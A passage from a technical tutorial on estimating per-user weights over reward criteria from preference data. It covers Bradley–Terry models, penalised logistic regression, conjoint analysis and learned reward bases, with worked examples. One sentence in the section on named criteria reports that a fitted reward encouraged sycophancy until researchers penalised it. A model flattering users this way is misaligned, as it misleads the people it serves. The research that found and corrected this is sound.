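# Estimating per-user weights over reward criteria from annotated preference data

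## The weighted-sum model of a person's preferences

A large language model can answer one prompt in many ways, and people disagree about which answer is best. To handle this, developers ask people to read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. They then use many thousands of these choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores a response to a prompt and gives preferred responses higher scores. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

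A personalised reward model scores responses separately for each person, rather than using one score for everybody as an ordinary reward model does. It uses a short list of properties that responses have to varying degrees, such as brevity or warmth, and gives each property a weight for how much the person cares about it. People don't have to state their weights, because the weights influence their choices. The statistical problem is to estimate the weights from those choices.

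### What a preference dataset contains

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual preference dataset as a list of triples: a prompt, the response an annotator preferred, and the response the annotator rejected. These triples don't record who the annotator was, which is needed to estimate anything about one person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses five-part entries: a rater ID, the prompt, the two responses, and the choice, coded 1 if the rater took the first response and 0 otherwise. The ID can be anonymous, but it must stay the same each time the same person answers. Barreto and colleagues call this a weak requirement, because particular raters already produce the labels and the ID only preserves that information.

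Many public datasets lack annotator IDs. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, list this among the gaps that led them to build PRISM, for which they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Every rating in PRISM links to a pseudonymous ID. HelpSteer2, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026), has only aggregated scores for each response and no annotator identity. Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected in five countries and describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, is a newer and larger dataset that keeps individual labels. The counts below come from their comparison of Community Alignment with PRISM and HH, Anthropic's older set of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness.

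| Dataset | Labelled choices | Annotators | Labels separable by annotator? | Median choices per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | No | Unknown |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Yes | 19 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Yes | 67 |

The raw labels do not always have the form "A over B". A *comparison* is one person's labelled choice between two responses to the same prompt. Annotators for Community Alignment picked one response out of four, which gives three comparisons because the winner beat each of the other three. PRISM's participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the interface stored its position as a score from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings partly because researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings.

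The datasets also differ in whether people judged the same material. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two annotators rate the same item, as *Whose Gold?* points out. Researchers therefore have to infer disagreement through a model of what each person likes. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, so researchers can see directly when two people disagree about the same responses.

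### One score for everyone

The ordinary reward model ignores the annotator field, if there is one, and fits a single function $r(x, y)$ of prompt $x$ and response $y$ to all the choices at once. To connect scores with choices, most developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*. Under this assumption the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

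where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 between the rewards gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to both responses changes nothing.

There is a small story behind the formula, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in their survey of the field. Each response has an underlying reward, random noise disturbs the comparison, and the annotator picks whichever response comes out ahead. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the logistic function is the result. Fitting then means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, or equivalently that minimise

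$$\sum \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\Big)$$

over all pairs of a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. A pair that the reward model scores as a tie adds 0.69 to this sum. A pair with a gap of 2 in the right direction adds 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction adds 2.13.

Halpern and colleagues note that standard practice treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting labels as noisy readings of one common truth. This is a reasonable approximation for tasks on which people mostly agree, but it can fail badly for subjective questions. Barreto and colleagues give the example of two responses, the first preferred by 51% of users and the second by 49%. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or mix the two answers in proportion to their popularity, which leaves everyone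 unhappy about half the time.

A pooled reward model fits those labels best when $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 0.51$, where the gap is the difference in reward between the two responses. The gap is then $\ln(0.51/0.49)$, or about 0.04, so the two responses get almost the same reward, even though there may be no user who regards them as almost equal. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a similar example with two users, one who prefers a formal response and one who prefers a casual response, where the shared reward averages the two signals and serves neither person.

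How much accuracy a single reward for all users loses in the 51/49 example depends on why the labels are split. Barreto and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks one of two responses and succeeds if a randomly drawn user prefers it. Let $z_h$ be the probability that user $h$ prefers the first response. If the player must pick before seeing the user, the best achievable success rate is the larger of $\mathbb{E}[z_h]$ and $1 - \mathbb{E}[z_h]$. If the player sees the user first, it is $\mathbb{E}[\max(z_h, 1 - z_h)]$, which is never lower. When every user in the example has a firm preference, seeing the user first raises the success rate from 0.51 to 1. But the same labels would also arise if every user were close to indifferent and chose the first response 51% of the time, and then seeing the user first would gain nothing. The case for personal rewards therefore depends on users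 differing from one another in a stable way, which disagreement in the labels does not establish on its own.

### Criteria, weights and difference vectors

A separate reward model for each person would need far more labels than any one person supplies. The weighted-sum model needs fewer labels from each person because it uses the same reward criteria for everyone and estimates only the weights individually. It has three parts.

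A *criterion* is one scored property of a response. The scores of a response on all the criteria form a list, $\phi(x, y)$. A developer can name the criteria in advance or learn them from many annotators' choices. Barreto and colleagues stress that annotators don't have to put the criteria into words when the criteria are learned.

A *weight vector* $w_u$ holds one number per criterion for user $u$. Each number is how much, and in which direction, the user's reward depends on that criterion. The reward multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the products:

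$$r_u(x, y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x, y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x, y).$$

The *difference vector* of a comparison is $d = \phi(x, A) - \phi(x, B)$, the criterion scores of the first response minus those of the second. Because the reward is a plain sum, the gap in reward between A and B is just $w_u \cdot d$, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$P_u(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma(w_u \cdot d).$$

The model's prediction depends on the two responses only through $d$ and on the person only through $w_u$.

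Suppose responses are scored from 0 to 1 on two criteria, detail and warmth. Response A is thorough and rather dry, with scores (0.8, 0.2). Response B is brief and friendly, with scores (0.3, 0.9). The difference vector is (0.5, −0.7) because A has more detail and less warmth. One user, Ana, has weights (1.5, −0.5), so she values detail and finds warmth mildly irritating. Her reward gap is 1.5 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × (−0.7) = 0.75 + 0.35 = 1.10, and she picks A with probability 0.75. Nearly a third of that gap comes from B's friendliness, which lowers B's reward for her. Another user, Ben, has weights (0.2, 1.0). His gap is 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60, so he picks A with probability 0.35.

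If Ana and Ben supplied equal numbers of labels on this pair, about 55% of the labels would favor A, and a pooled reward model would score A slightly higher than B. Showing A to both of them matches their choices 55% of the time, compared with 70% for showing A to Ana and B to Ben.

The simplest use of the weights is to generate several candidate responses and return the one with the highest reward for the user, as Barreto and colleagues did with up to 40 candidates per prompt. The weights can also steer a model at run time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that train one language model per criterion and combine them according to any weight vector when a request arrives. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses a person's estimated weights directly as the proportions for merging such models' parameters.

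Ana's negative weight on warmth would not be allowed in Bose and colleagues' own model, which requires each user's weights to be zero or positive and to sum to one. This makes the weights read like shares of attention, but it also means that no user can dislike a criterion that another user likes. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* and tested both versions on artificial users with opposed tastes. With a single learned criterion, the version without negative weights predicted 51% of the choices not used in fitting, about the same as guessing, while the version with signed weights predicted 89%. With two criteria, the restricted version also reached 89%, because the second criterion could be the opposite of the first, as "long" is of "brief". The restricted version can therefore represent dislikes,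 but it may need extra criteria to do so.

The overall size of a weight vector also describes how closely a person's choices follow the criteria. Doubling Ana's weights to (3.0, −1.0) doesn't change her ranking of any set of responses, but it raises her probability of picking A from 0.75 to 0.90. With smaller weights, a person's choices look more random.

### Where the model comes from

Marketing researchers have estimated personal weights for half a century using *conjoint analysis*, a family of methods for measuring how buyers trade one product attribute against another. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) traces it to a 1964 paper on measurement by Luce and Tukey and to the first marketing article on the subject, by Green and Rao in 1971. One of its examples is a study of credit cards with 12 attributes, including the annual price, the cash rebate and the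 baggage insurance. These attributes allow 186,624 possible cards. The researchers reduced these to 64 profiles, chosen so that the attributes varied independently, and asked each respondent to consider only eight. Researchers who compare AI responses can rarely vary attributes independently, because the properties of generated text tend to be correlated. More detailed answers, for example, are usually longer.

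Green and colleagues call the weighted sum above the *vector model*, with a respondent's importance weights multiplying a product's attribute levels. They compare it with an *ideal-point model*, in which a respondent likes a product less the further it lies from some preferred level. A weighted sum can also represent an ideal point if its criteria include a squared term. This matters for a criterion like length, because people mostly want answers of some middling length, while a positive weight on length alone implies that they want ever longer ones. Suppose a user's reward is $-a(\phi - m)^2$, where $\phi$ is the length of a response, $m$ is the length the user likes best, and $a$ is a positive number for how strongly the user minds departures from it. This expands to $2am\,\phi - a\,\phi^2 - am^2$. The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect comparisons, and the rest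 is a weighted sum of length and squared length. Users with different ideal lengths have different weights on these two criteria. The model only has to be linear in the weights, so the criteria themselves can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that a person has included them or an algorithm has found them.

Economists arrived at much the same formula through *discrete-choice models*, which predict how people choose from a finite set of options, such as ways of getting to work. Daniel McFadden developed the approach in the 1970s, with an early statement in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). He wrote in Access Magazine that he drew on psychological work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{w \cdot \phi}$, where $\phi$ lists the option's attributes. *Efficient Personalization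 of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) applies this version to feedback on generated content and notes that with two options it is the Bradley–Terry model.

The idea of pooling many people's choices to learn the criteria comes from recommender systems. Bose and colleagues describe *collaborative ranking* using a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, such as a film, and a reward in every cell. Each user has compared only a few pairs of items, so most of the table is blank. We fill in the rest by assuming that each user's row is a weighted combination of a small number of patterns shared by all users. The patterns are the criteria, and the weights in the combination are the user's weight vector.

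The table cannot be applied directly to language models. Each item would be a prompt together with a response, and with a vocabulary of at least 32,000 word-pieces and texts that can run to thousands of them, the table would have more columns than any computer could store. Bose and colleagues therefore replace the columns with a function that computes the criterion scores of any text, including text that no user has seen.

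## Estimating one person's weights over named criteria

The quickest way to get a function that scores any text is to list criteria and have a person or a model score the text on each one. The list is fixed before anyone's choices are collected, so only the weights have to be estimated.

### Where the criteria and their scores come from

Human ratings are the oldest source of scores for each criterion. HelpSteer2's annotators rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a developer can train a model to predict those five ratings for new text. This gives careful scores, but each new criterion requires another round of rating. A developer can also use a separate reward model for each criterion, if suitable ones exist.

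Most recent work prompts a language model instead. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares how likely a small language model is to write a given response under two instructions, one describing "an emotional AI assistant" and one describing a plain assistant. The response's score for emotion is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Adding a criterion requires one new adjective, and *Drift* uses about 40. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) prompts a small model for a score from 1 to 5 and averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model puts probability 0.40 on a 3, 0.55 on a 4 and 0.05 on a 5, the score is 3.65 rather than 4, the most likely score.

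If every response gets the same score on a criterion, its entry in every difference vector is zero, and no number of choices can reveal the person's weight on it. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for style personalisation, started from 112 candidate principles for responses, which language models had proposed and people had pruned. It dropped 24 because a model judge's scores on them varied too little.

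The wording of the criteria matters too. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) require that a higher score always mean more of one behaviour, so they score excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback as two criteria rather than as two ends of one scale. A user who likes a moderate tone then has negative weights on both, which together represent a preference for the middle, much as the squared term does for length.

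### The fit

Take one person and number the comparisons, so that comparison $i$ has difference vector $d_i$, label $y_i$ (1 for the first response, 0 for the second) and predicted probability $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot d_i)$. The log-likelihood is the pooled reward model's loss with its sign reversed, summed over this person's choices alone:

$$\ell(w) = \sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big].$$

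This is ordinary logistic regression with difference vectors as inputs and no constant term. Listing a pair in the opposite order flips the sign of $d_i$ and swaps the label, so the likelihood stays the same. We can therefore put the chosen response first and set every $y_i$ to 1.

To find the best weights we need the slope of this function,

$$\nabla \ell(w) = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, d_i .$$

Each choice shifts the weights along its difference vector, and the shift is larger when the current weights gave that choice a lower probability. A choice that the model already gave a probability of 0.95 hardly changes the weights.

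We also need the curvature, a matrix with one row and one column per criterion:

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}.$$

Comparisons with $p$ near 0.5 get the most weight in this matrix, because $p(1-p)$ is largest there. The matrix is the negative Hessian of the log-likelihood and is positive semidefinite, so the log-likelihood is concave and every local maximum is a global one. Any method that keeps increasing the log-likelihood therefore approaches the same maximum, if one exists.

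A *ridge penalty* subtracts $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ from the log-likelihood, so that large weights cost something. Newton's method then replaces the hill with a parabola of the same slope and curvature and jumps to its top:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \Big(\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,d_i - \lambda w\Big).$$

With 20 criteria this means solving 20 equations in 20 unknowns a few times over, which a laptop does in well under a second.

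### Four choices that fit too well

Suppose Ana makes four choices between responses scored on detail and warmth. Subtracting the rejected response's scores from the chosen response's scores gives the difference vectors (0.5, −0.7), (0.6, 0.2), (−0.2, −0.6) and (0.3, −0.1). The first vector comes from the pair in the earlier example.

Weights of (1, −1) give the chosen responses leads of 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so they predict all four choices. Doubling the weights to (2, −2) doubles every lead and makes every choice more probable. The log-likelihood rises from −1.80 at (1, −1) to −0.05 at (10, −10), and it approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so no weights maximize it. Statisticians call such data *separable*. The data don't determine the ratio of the two weights either. Any positive weight on detail predicts all four choices when combined with a negative weight on warmth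 between a third and three times its size.

The penalty restores a maximum. At $w = 0$ every $p_i$ is 0.5, so the slope is half the sum of the difference vectors, or (0.6, −0.6). The curvature is a quarter of $\sum d_i d_i^\top$, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ added to the diagonal the first Newton step solves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.285 & -0.035 \\ -0.035 & 0.325 \end{pmatrix} w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

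which gives about (1.90, −1.64). Three more steps settle at (2.27, −2.08). Other penalties give quite different answers:

| Penalty λ | Estimated weights (detail, warmth) | Probability given to Ana's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.49, −0.48) | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | (2.27, −2.08) | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | (5.81, −5.53) | 0.999 |
| 0 | No finite estimate | Approaches 1 |

The direction hardly changes from row to row, while the penalty determines almost all of the length. Because Ana's four choices are separable, they give some information about what she likes but almost none about how consistently she likes it. A developer has to choose λ another way, usually by testing which value best predicts choices left out of the fit.

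Ana's real weights are (1.5, −0.5), which make the third comparison an exact tie. By chance, she chose the response that was both less detailed and less warm, and this led the fit to give warmth a large negative weight. A person with her weights gives exactly these four answers about 16% of the time, so the result is not especially unlikely. One choice in the other direction is enough to make the estimate finite. If she also picks a warmer, less detailed response, with difference vector (−0.3, 0.4), no weights can predict all five choices, and the unpenalized fit is (2.16, −1.34).

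Separable data are common in practice. If a person has made no more comparisons than there are criteria, and the difference vectors are linearly independent, some set of weights scores every chosen response exactly 1 higher than the rejected one. The median PRISM annotator has 19 labelled choices, so weights on almost any list of 20 criteria could fit those choices perfectly, even if the criteria were meaningless.

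Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1. Their estimate is then the sum of the difference vectors, rescaled to that length, which for Ana is (0.71, −0.71). It can't grow without bound, and a new choice only requires adding another difference vector to the sum and rescaling, but it doesn't measure consistency. They report that logistic regression was far less stable with few examples. As they describe it, though, they labelled each winning response 1 and each losing response 0 separately instead of fitting the differences, so we can infer little from that result about the penalised fit above.

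### FaST: twenty criteria and a shared questionnaire

FaST is the most complete version of this approach for language models. All users answer the same questionnaire, which has fewer than 100 prompts with several ready-made responses to each. Thonet and colleagues give GPT-4o the questionnaire and ask for 20 criteria that distinguish the responses, each with a description of its lowest and highest score. They don't include any user's choices, so the criteria are the same for everyone. A smaller model then scores every response on every criterion.

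Thonet and colleagues fit each user's weights with McFadden's formula for choices among several options, because users pick one response out of three or four. They prove that the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and solve it by gradient descent. Their objective has no penalty term, but stopping after at most 500 steps also keeps the weights finite.

They built two datasets to test it. DnD has 129 situations from a fantasy role-playing game, each with three possible actions, and ten characters who choose among them. ELIP has 100 open-ended questions, each with four answers, and eight users. The users cover every combination of three preferences: simple or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. GPT-4o made all the choices, playing both the characters and the users. It also wrote the responses and the criteria.

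Fitting used half of each dataset, leaving 64 prompts per character in DnD and 50 per user in ELIP. The table gives the share of unseen choices predicted correctly. Phi-4-Mini, a small open model, did the scoring or served as the prompted model, except in the conventional reward model, where it was the network being trained.

| Method | DnD | ELIP |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Prompting a model with all the user's past choices | 45.5% | 30.0% |
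| Conventional reward model, trained per user | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| Compositional Preference Model, an earlier method, on the same criteria | 66.5% | 72.8% |
| FaST | 69.4% | 75.3% |

The conventional reward model got 96% or more of its training choices right, against 75% and 81% for FaST. It has billions of parameters and had largely memorised the answers, whereas FaST's twenty weights are too few to memorise much. Once the scores existed, fitting the weights for all eight ELIP users took about seven seconds on one processor, while training the reward models took about 50 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

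The margins are modest, however, and they depend on the scorer. With Llama-3.2-3B in place of Phi-4-Mini, FaST's lead over the conventional reward model shrank to 1.3 points on DnD and 0.1 on ELIP. Thonet and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Using the model's single most likely score, instead of averaging over its uncertainty, lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on both datasets with Phi-4-Mini, and by 5.5 and 9.0 points with Llama. Splitting each choice into separate pairs lowered it by 1.3 points on DnD and hardly at all on ELIP. Doubling the list to 40 criteria made no difference. So accuracy seems to depend more on how well the criteria are scored than on the details of the fit. The weights still need to be fitted, though, because accuracy dropped to 43% and 39% when they were set to the average scores of the responses a user had chosen. Such an average mostly reflects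 what all the responses have in common, and only the differences between them show the user's taste.

Thonet and colleagues then used each user's weights to train a language model for that user, by sampling ten answers to a prompt and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring one. A GPT-4o-mini judge that knew the user's profile preferred the result to the untuned model's answer 77% of the time, averaged over the two datasets. The same procedure with a conventional reward model won 74% of the time. On ELIP, the advantage over the conventional reward model disappeared, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on the choices without a reward model, did slightly better than both.

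### Asking people for their reasons

When two responses differ in ten ways, a person's choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. One remedy is to ask the person. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They used an invented task in which people choose mushrooms by colour, smell, weight and other features.

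Peng and colleagues collect two extra kinds of answer. People may say which mushroom is better on each feature separately, and these answers add a second loss to the fit, weighted equally with the usual one. People may also say which features decided their choice. Peng and colleagues infer that the unmentioned features were irrelevant to that choice, so swapping their values between the two mushrooms would not have changed the answer. Each swap produces a new comparison with the old label.

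In terms of difference vectors, a swap flips the sign of the irrelevant entry. Suppose Ana says that detail alone decided her first choice, (0.5, −0.7). We add (0.5, 0.7) with the same label. The two pushes on the weight for warmth cancel at first, leaving only the push on detail. With λ = 0.1, the estimate moves from (2.27, −2.08) to (2.99, −1.13). The weight for warmth is now 0.38 times the weight for detail in magnitude, close to the true ratio of one third. Ana's remark wasn't quite accurate, since the other answer's friendliness also put her off. The method still works as long as the swapped comparison goes the same way, which it does for Ana.

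With simulated answers, using both extras together required fewer comparisons than plain choices to learn an accurate reward. It helped most when only one of six features mattered. The pattern also held on a flight-booking task with 20 reward functions. For this task, real people had described the preferences in their own words, and GPT-4 picked out the relevant features.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each kind of question. People who described their reasons did not find the task significantly harder or take significantly longer than people who only chose, while people who had to judge every feature took longer and were more frustrated. But with 12 people per group, only a large difference would have shown up. The experimenters also gave participants a reward function and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, instead of asking for their own tastes.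 Participants therefore knew their reasons exactly, while people judging AI responses often don't.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested a similar idea on people's own preferences, with 450 participants judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. A language model proposed ten named dimensions for each domain, such as privacy or emotional depth. Each participant made 20 choices, and a penalised logistic regression estimated their ten weights. In some conditions, participants also saw up to three inferences after each choice, of the form "you like this" or "you aren't into that", and could correct them. A second penalty, centred on these corrections, pulled the weights towards what the person had affirmed instead of towards zero.

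The named dimensions alone predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points better than ten random directions on dilemmas, and 6.8 points better on films. Letting people correct their profile by keeping or deleting each inference added another 4.5 points on dilemmas but nothing on films. Letting them correct it by choosing a level on a five-step scale added 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on films. Participants preferred the corrected profile in every condition, even the one in which it predicted their choices no better, so a person's approval of their own weights is poor evidence that the weights are accurate.

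*P-GenRM* (2026) reports a compatible result for AI responses, where adding users' explicitly stated criteria to their history made personalised scoring more accurate.

### Weights over rubric items

A *rubric* is a checklist of named criteria for judging responses, and many developers now train models on rubric scores. Most 2026 work on rubric weights fits them to something other than a person. Fitting a weight vector for each user seems the obvious next step, since the rubric already supplies the criteria.

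*EcomWriteBench* (2026) fits weights to human choices between pieces of e-commerce writing. This is the same exercise as estimating one person's weights, except that the weights vary by task instead of by judge. A single set of weights agreed with 85.2% of the choices, separate weights for each category with 87.1%, and separate weights for each task with 89.0%. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) estimates the weights from the prompt and the rubric alone. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) personalises the rubric items instead of the weights. It writes a rubric for each user from their history and passes a response only if it satisfies every item. The study by Wojtowicz and colleagues comes closest to estimating per-user rubric weights with real participants, although its dimensions described films and dilemmas.

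Asking users how important each criterion is may not be a reliable substitute for fitting their weights. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), using a benchmark's official importance ratings instead of equal weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. If responses barely differ in accuracy but differ widely in tone, a large weight on accuracy may have no effect on their ranking. For the same reason, two fitted weights are comparable only if their criteria vary over similar ranges. Learned weights also need labelled data and overfit easily, according to the same paper. Overfitting is a greater danger with one person's labels than with a whole benchmark's.

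### What a named list can miss

One reason to name the criteria is statistical, since a few dozen choices can support only about ten or twenty weights. Another is that people can read the weights and change them, which an ordinary reward model doesn't allow. In ELIP, the user who likes simple, short, funny answers got weights of 0.41 on humour, 0.40 on visual imagery and −0.27 on precision, which seems right. Gaebler and colleagues fitted a single set of weights for everybody to AI rankings over 89 items drawn from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They found that the fitted reward encouraged sycophancy, so they changed it by hand to penalise sycophancy instead. The models they then trained were much less swayed by users' stated opinions.

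Readable weights are not necessarily correct. FaST's largest weight for Grog, an impulsive half-orc barbarian, is 0.35 on assessing and reducing risk, but his weights on caution and self-preservation are both about −0.2. Because the three criteria overlap, the fit can offset a weight on one with weights on the others, and a reader who looked only at the largest weight would wrongly conclude that Grog is cautious.

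The more serious objection is that the list may leave out something the person cares about. In ELIP, users differ on three tastes, one of which is whether they prefer concise or detailed explanations, but length is not among the 20 criteria that GPT-4o proposed. The closest is precision, defined as how precise and detailed an explanation is. Such omissions lower accuracy and also shift the remaining weights, which compensate for the missing one.

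Kim and colleagues fitted the same kind of weights over HelpSteer2's five attributes and over their own pool of about 40. HelpSteer2's five predicted preferences less accurately, even though people had rated them carefully. The larger pool still did better when reduced to the five attributes with the largest weights, so the advantage came from having a wide pool to select from. The evidence on real people is thin, though, because only six PRISM users had enough labels to be included.

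*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) suggests how much the right list of criteria can help. Reward models given no information about the user picked the preferred response 70–75% of the time, while a judge given the user's true criteria was right about 98% of the time. The 98% is an upper bound, because the benchmark treats those criteria as the ground truth. Such a list isn't available for real users, and writing one seems especially hard for AI responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues generated 15 dimensions for AI responses, including conciseness, structure and depth. These covered 6% of the variation between responses in a language model's internal representation, compared with 15–17% for films, dilemmas and wines. Much of the uncovered variation may not matter to anyone. On films and dilemmas, the named dimensions predicted choices at least as well as an equal number of directions chosen to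 cover as much variation as possible.

A compromise is to find the criteria in the data first and name them afterwards. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) does this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's internal representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small number of readable features accounted for much of the preference signal across seven datasets. On the Community Alignment dataset, giving each annotator separate weights over the more subjective features predicted choices better than using shared weights.

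## Learning the criteria and the weights together

A developer can avoid the gaps in a list fixed in advance by learning the criteria from users' choices while estimating each user's weights. The learned criteria, which all users share, form the *basis*, and the number of criteria is the *rank*. Each criterion is at first an unnamed score that helps predict what each user will choose.

### A mostly empty table

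The table from collaborative ranking needs one change here: each column is a comparison instead of an item. A cell contains 1 if the user chose the first response, 0 if the user chose the second, and nothing if the user never saw that pair. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the probabilities behind this table as a product of two smaller tables:

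$$P = \sigma(WD).$$

Each row of $W$ is one user's weight vector, each column of $D$ is the difference vector of one comparison, and $\sigma$ applies to each entry of $WD$ separately. The probability for user $u$ and comparison $j$ is therefore $\sigma(w_u \cdot d_j)$, as before, except that the difference vectors are now unknown too.

One of their datasets has 1,500 users and 2,262 comparisons, so the full table has about 3.4 million cells. Roughly 110,000 choices fill 3% of them. With six criteria, the two smaller tables contain only 22,572 numbers, so those choices can be enough to estimate them even though 97% of the full table is empty.

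The model must also handle new texts, so the methods below compute the criterion scores $\phi(x,y)$ with a neural network instead of treating the columns of $D$ as free parameters. As a result, two pairs that differ in similar ways get similar difference vectors, even if no user has judged both.

### Why the joint fit is harder

If the criteria are known, fitting a person's weights is logistic regression, whose log-likelihood has a single peak. If the weights are known, fitting the difference vector of one comparison is also logistic regression, with the users' weights as inputs. When both are unknown, the prediction depends on products of unknowns, so the problem is *bilinear* and the log-likelihood no longer has a single peak.

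Learning the criteria and the weights together is not a convex problem, even with one user, one criterion and one comparison. Suppose the user chose the first response, so the loss is $\log(1+e^{-wd})$, where $w$ is the user's weight and $d$ is the difference between the two responses' scores on the criterion. The loss is 0.31 at $w=1$, $d=1$ and also at $w=-1$, $d=-1$, because liking brevity is the same as disliking length. Halfway between them, at $w=0$, $d=0$, the loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. In a convex problem, the loss at the halfway point could not be higher than at both ends. The slope there is also zero, so gradient descent never moves if it starts at that point, and moves slowly at first if it starts nearby.

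Training can fail in more ways on larger problems. If two criteria start with identical scores and identical weights, they receive identical corrections at every step, so they stay identical. Training can also stall with two criteria capturing the same common taste and none capturing a rarer one. Shenfeld and colleagues describe many local minima, strong sensitivity to the starting point, and degenerate solutions in which the users' weights carry no information. Each user added to the training data also adds unknowns.

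Three groups proposed nearly the same model in 2025. They differ mainly in how much of the network they train and how they handle these problems.

### One network with many outputs

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues is the most direct of the three. They take Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google, and replace its final layer with $d$ outputs, one per criterion. Each rater $h$ has a weight vector $w_h$ of the same length. Writing $\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$ for the difference vector and $z$ for the label, training minimises

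$$-\sum \big[\, z \log \sigma(w_h \cdot \Delta\phi) + (1-z)\log \sigma(-w_h \cdot \Delta\phi) \,\big]$$

over all the raters' choices. The loss printed in the paper omits $\sigma$ and takes the logarithm of $w_h \cdot \Delta\phi$ directly, which is undefined when that number is negative. The logistic function clearly belongs there, because the derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model and the paper describes fitting a new user's weights as logistic regression.

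Each choice now updates both the rater's weights and the network. The weights move along the difference vector, as in the fit for one person, and the network changes so that the chosen response's scores move along the rater's weights. If a rater has a large positive weight on the third criterion, their choices raise the third score of the responses they pick, while a negative weight lowers it. Two people who consistently disagree can therefore teach the network the same criterion through weights of opposite sign, whereas their labels would cancel out in a pooled reward model.

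Barreto and colleagues tested this on about 61,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They simulated raters who either like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties, such as a response's length, its share of adverbs, and its share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. They trained the network on the raters' choices without giving it the 13 properties. By default, they used 60 raters and passed over the data about three times, drawing a random rater to label each pair on each pass. The simulated raters never made mistakes, so learning from them is easier than learning from people.

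Barreto and colleagues also tested whether learning the criteria requires knowing which rater gave each label. They trained an ordinary pooled reward model, froze everything except its last layer, and fitted a separate last layer for each new user from ten choices. This predicted 62.9% of unseen choices, compared with 62.6% for the pooled model and 70.5% for the reward-feature model, which learns the criteria and weights jointly. They concluded that criteria learned from pooled labels do not capture how people differ. However, the frozen model required estimating 1,024 weights per user from ten choices, compared with 32 in the reward-feature model. Some of the gap probably comes from having too many weights rather than the wrong criteria.

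### Starting from a factored table

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF ("personalization via reward factorization"), uses the same model with a smaller network, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They focus mostly on the starting point. They begin with a *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes a table as a sum of layers. Each layer has one number per row, one number per column, and an overall strength called its singular value. The layers are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the sum of the first $K$ layers is the closest approximation to the table, in squared error, that any $K$ layers can give.

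In this small table of choices, we code the first response as 1 and the second as −1 so that 0 can mark an empty cell.

| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | 0 (not asked) |
| Cara | 1 | −1 | 1 |

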